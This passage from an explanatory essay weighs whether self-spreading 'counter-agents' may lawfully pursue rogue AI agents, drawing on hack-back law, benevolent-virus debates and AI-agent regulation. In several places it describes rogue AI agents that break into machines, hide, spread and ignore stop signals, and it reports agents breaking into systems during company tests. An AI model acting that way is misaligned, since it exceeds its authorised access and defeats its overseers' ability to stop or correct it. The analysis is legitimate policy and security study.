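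The US Senate's *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* would let licence holders use malware against the overseas property of foreign people and groups that the President has named in a public registry. Licence holders would have to post a bond and keep a log of all their actions for at least five years, and they could not knowingly act against an American. But nobody could sue them over anything the licence expressly authorised, so the compensation that the reply about payment depends on would not be available, at least in American courts.

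*Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a White House memorandum that President Trump signed on 12 August without waiting for Congress, sets up a programme in which vetted American companies can break into the systems of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. Officials from the Justice and Homeland Security departments must approve each operation in writing before the company acts. They can't approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone. A company that finds it has gone beyond what they approved, for instance by reaching a computer in the United States, must stop and report it at once.

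The security team probably couldn't use this programme. It covers only foreign groups that commit crimes against American interests, and a rogue agent may have no such group behind it. Even if a foreign gang had launched the agent, the approval rules would be very poorly suited to a program that spreads. Officials could hardly judge the danger to life when nobody had identified the machines it would enter, and the program might enter a computer before detecting that it was American.

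The memorandum also lets the departments require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract. At the upper end of the range of costs in Morris's case, that would cover about nineteen installations, and the memorandum doesn't say that any of the money would go to the owners. Cooley considers it unclear whether the law enforcement exemption protects a private company acting for the government, so an injured owner might still be able to sue.

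DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that by mid-October the government had not settled how to pay or protect the companies. Bailey (2026) predicts in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble* that executives of companies large enough to matter will turn down work with such ill-defined risks.

The security expert Bruce Schneier opposes the whole idea of hacking back. In *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?*, Schneier (2026) points out that the computer that seems to be attacking may itself be under someone else's control, so its owner is a victim too. A company that hits back at a criminal's own server can sometimes hope to avoid this problem, but a counter-agent can't, because it has to enter the victims' machines.

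### Machines in other countries

A judge in Texas cannot give permission on behalf of an owner in Brazil. Weaver and Ellis note that even a government-authorised worm is subject to the law of the country where the computer is located. If the worm did enough damage, that country might treat it as an act of war. Cooley warns that a contract with the US government does not give companies in the American programme immunity from foreign prosecution or lawsuits.

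The objection from sovereignty is the argument from equal treatment applied to governments. If the United States may send a program through Brazilian machines because it has good reasons, Brazil may send one through American machines when it thinks its own reasons are good. American officials would be very unlikely to accept that. The August memorandum singles out the accidental targeting of American people and systems as a reason to stop, which suggests how seriously its drafters would take a foreign program entering American systems.

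One argument for entering machines in another country is that a government that leaves a rogue agent running on its territory lets it attack everyone else, and most of the countries with PlugX infections never took up Sekoia's offer to remove them. But other countries can complain, press for action or block traffic from the affected machines before they consider entering them. The memorandum also presumes that a foreign criminal group is independent of any government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. If that presumption were wrong in some case, an American company would have attacked a foreign state while believing it was chasing criminals.

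### Programs that wait for an invitation

All these difficulties come from entering machines without their owners' permission. In the 1990s some researchers asked whether a program could copy itself around a network and still have permission on every machine it entered.

Fred Cohen, who gave computer viruses their first formal definition in the 1980s, thought a virus could be benevolent. His 1991 paper *A Case for Benevolent Viruses* proposed "maintenance viruses" to do routine work for administrators, such as deleting old files and checking for errors, as USC Viterbi recounts. IT World Canada's *Viruses* describes a more ambitious proposal of his, for programs that would move around a network and recruit hardware as they needed it, so that they outlasted the machines they ran on. The same abilities would make a rogue agent hard to remove.

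Cohen built safeguards into the maintenance virus. According to Bontchev, it ran only on machines where the administrator had placed a certain file as an invitation. Each copy kept a record of how much work it had done, and copies that did too little were shut down automatically, which was supposed to limit the number of copies. An administrator who wanted the virus gone could delete the file.

Bontchev was more sceptical. For his 1994 paper, he asked members of an online forum on computer viruses why they disliked the idea of a good virus, and sorted their answers into twelve objections. Six are technical, including the lack of control after release and the difficulty of recalling a faulty copy. Four concern ethics and law, including changes to people's data without permission and the risk that someone will turn a good virus into a bad one. The last two are that people don't trust such programs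 and don't like the word "virus".

The virus that removes other viruses is the closest thing on Bontchev's list to a counter-agent, and ten of the twelve objections apply to it. Some such viruses already existed. One called Den_Zuko removed a virus called Brain and took its place, so it seems closer to Welchia than to a helpful program. Several of the ten objections, such as the waste of attaching a copy to every file on the disk, arise only for a program that lives inside other programs, so they don't apply to a counter-agent today. The objections about control, faults, permission and misuse apply in full.

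Cohen's maintenance virus did better, but Bontchev found two serious faults in it. Each machine could delete its own old files on a schedule, so the copying was unnecessary. The virus also checked only the name of the invitation file, so there was no proof that the invitation came from the administrator or that the virus itself was genuine. An attacker could have altered the virus and spread it the same way.

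Bontchev showed that even the natural remedy, asking the owner on the screen, can be dangerous. If the computer controls life-support equipment and the visiting program holds up an urgent task until somebody answers its question, a patient could die.

Bontchev therefore proposed that the program do nothing unless an administrator had requested it. The administrator would sign the request with a cryptographic key, and the program would prove its own identity before it started. The administrator could also stop it with a signed message. Bontchev admitted that the key system this required did not yet exist.

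A counter-agent on those terms would pass the test of equal treatment, because every owner would have asked for it. But it would do little against an agent on four hundred machines whose owners don't know it is there. Bontchev's best example of a beneficial program that copies itself was a company's antivirus software. It checked each computer at login and refused it access to the network if the user declined an update. He acknowledged that most people would simply call that an update. He thought the two sides disagreed mainly because they meant different things by "virus".

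### Tokens and maps

In 2005, Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity proposed putting the limits outside the program. *Nematodes* (Naraine, 2005) describes his plan for strictly controlled worms that companies, internet providers and governments would release on their own networks. He called them nematodes, after the worms that farmers use against pests. Servers would respond only to requests from networks cleared for the worm. Aitel argued that this would protect large networks for "pennies on the dollar", and expected such worms to be on sale within five years. He conceded that worms are hard to write and aim, and that they use a lot of bandwidth.

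The proposal also allowed for a map of permitted routes, which might let a copy already inside a company's private network go to any other address in it. Weaver and Ellis asked what would happen if the map was wrong. Many organisations use the same private addresses internally. If an employee took an infected laptop to a client's office, the copy on it could find addresses there that the map permitted and enter the client's machines while following the map exactly. A vulnerability scanner can also have a bad entry in its target list, but that error affects only the machines the entry names, whereas a worm repeats its error from each new machine it enters.

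Weaver and Ellis object to tokens because the same machines could accept updates instead, and this objection applies to the permission servers too. A worm could find forgotten machines that are on nobody's list, as Aitel might have answered, but those machines would have no token either, so the worm would have to leave them alone or break its own rule.

Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft research revives 'friendly worm' ideas* (2008) reported that researchers at Microsoft in Cambridge, England, had revived the idea by suggesting that patches spread from computer to computer by worm-like methods to reduce the load on networks. In *Benevolent Worms*, Schneier objected that good software distribution gives users a choice and lets them uninstall, while a successful worm does neither. He argued that making a program a better worm therefore makes it a worse way to distribute software, and vice versa.

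Owner choice and fast spread are compatible when the choice comes first. In Shakkottai and Srikant's model, machines whose owners have subscribed can pass a patch to one another very quickly. Schneier's claim that the two conflict is therefore slightly too strong, but it holds for owners who haven't subscribed. A program must either spread slowly while it gives them a real choice or spread without their permission.

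### Saying whose program it is

Even an owner who would welcome a counter-agent needs to know that the program is one. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues propose systems that would give each running AI agent an identifier and tie its actions to a person or company who can answer for them. They also propose ways to report incidents and undo some of an agent's actions.

A counter-agent could carry such an identifier, and its sender would have good reason to make it genuine. A rogue agent might carry a stolen identifier or none at all. Identifiers would still be useful against it, since machines could refuse any agent without one. But each machine would need software to check them, so Weaver and Ellis's objection applies again. A program that announces itself may also warn its target. The White House memorandum defines surveillance operations as entering systems with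 the intent to remain undetected.

Governments have begun to regulate AI agents, mostly by regulating the companies that supply the models. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed break-ins by their agents. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web.

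The United States relies more on promises. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

Rules of this kind may make rogue agents rarer, but they don't settle whether anyone may send a program after one. They also wouldn't cover a counter-agent that was only a short script, because it would contain no AI model. The older law against computer trespass applies to the senders of both kinds of program, and their liability depends on whether they had authorisation.

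### Rule by rule

The comparison below assumes a rogue agent whose operator is absent or hostile, and a counter-agent whose sender wants to follow the rules.

| Rule | Rogue agent | Counter-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Has none, by definition | Owners or a court can give it |
| Identification | May hide, or use a stolen identity | Can prove who sent it, but may alert its target |
| Limits on targets | Enters whatever it can | Sender can set limits, but a fault or an outdated map can defeat them |
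| Expiry | None, unless its developer built one in | Sender can set a date, which depends on each machine's clock |
| Stop signal | May ignore one, though a provider may be able to cut off its model | Works on every copy that can receive it |
| Records | Any logs are probably with the model's provider | Sender can keep them if copies can report back |
| Notice | Nobody tells the owner | Sender can tell owners it manages to identify |
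| Liability | Falls on the operator, if anyone can find them | Falls on the sender, unless a law grants immunity |

The rules on permission, targets and liability can bind both programs because they apply to the people behind the programs. A court can hold an operator responsible for unauthorized entry even if nobody designed the program to comply. The rules on identification, expiry, stop signals, records and notice require someone to prepare the program before release or do work afterwards, so in practice only a cooperative operator can meet them.

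That operator does not have to be the one who sends a counter-agent. Anthropic was able to trace its agents' break-ins and work out whom to notify because it had kept records of its tests. Lawmakers could require every developer to keep such records and to have a tested way of stopping its agents. These duties would already apply if an agent went rogue, but they would not stop a criminal who ignored them.

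Holding the counter-agent to rules that its target will break could put it at a disadvantage. Vermeer feared that a hunter that had to wait for approval would lose to an AI that didn't. The police accept a similar handicap, and people let officers into their homes partly because officers follow rules that burglars ignore. A counter-agent without those rules might catch more rogue agents, but computer owners would have little reason to prefer it to the agent it was chasing.

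The recent American proposals meet some of the rules. The August memorandum requires approval, limits on targets, a duty to stop and reports to the government, and the letters-of-marque bill requires a log and a bond. Neither requires anyone to tell a machine's owner that a program has been there, although the FBI's warrants do require the FBI to try to notify owners. Without notice, an owner can't check for damage, object to the next visit or claim compensation, even if the sender follows every other rule.
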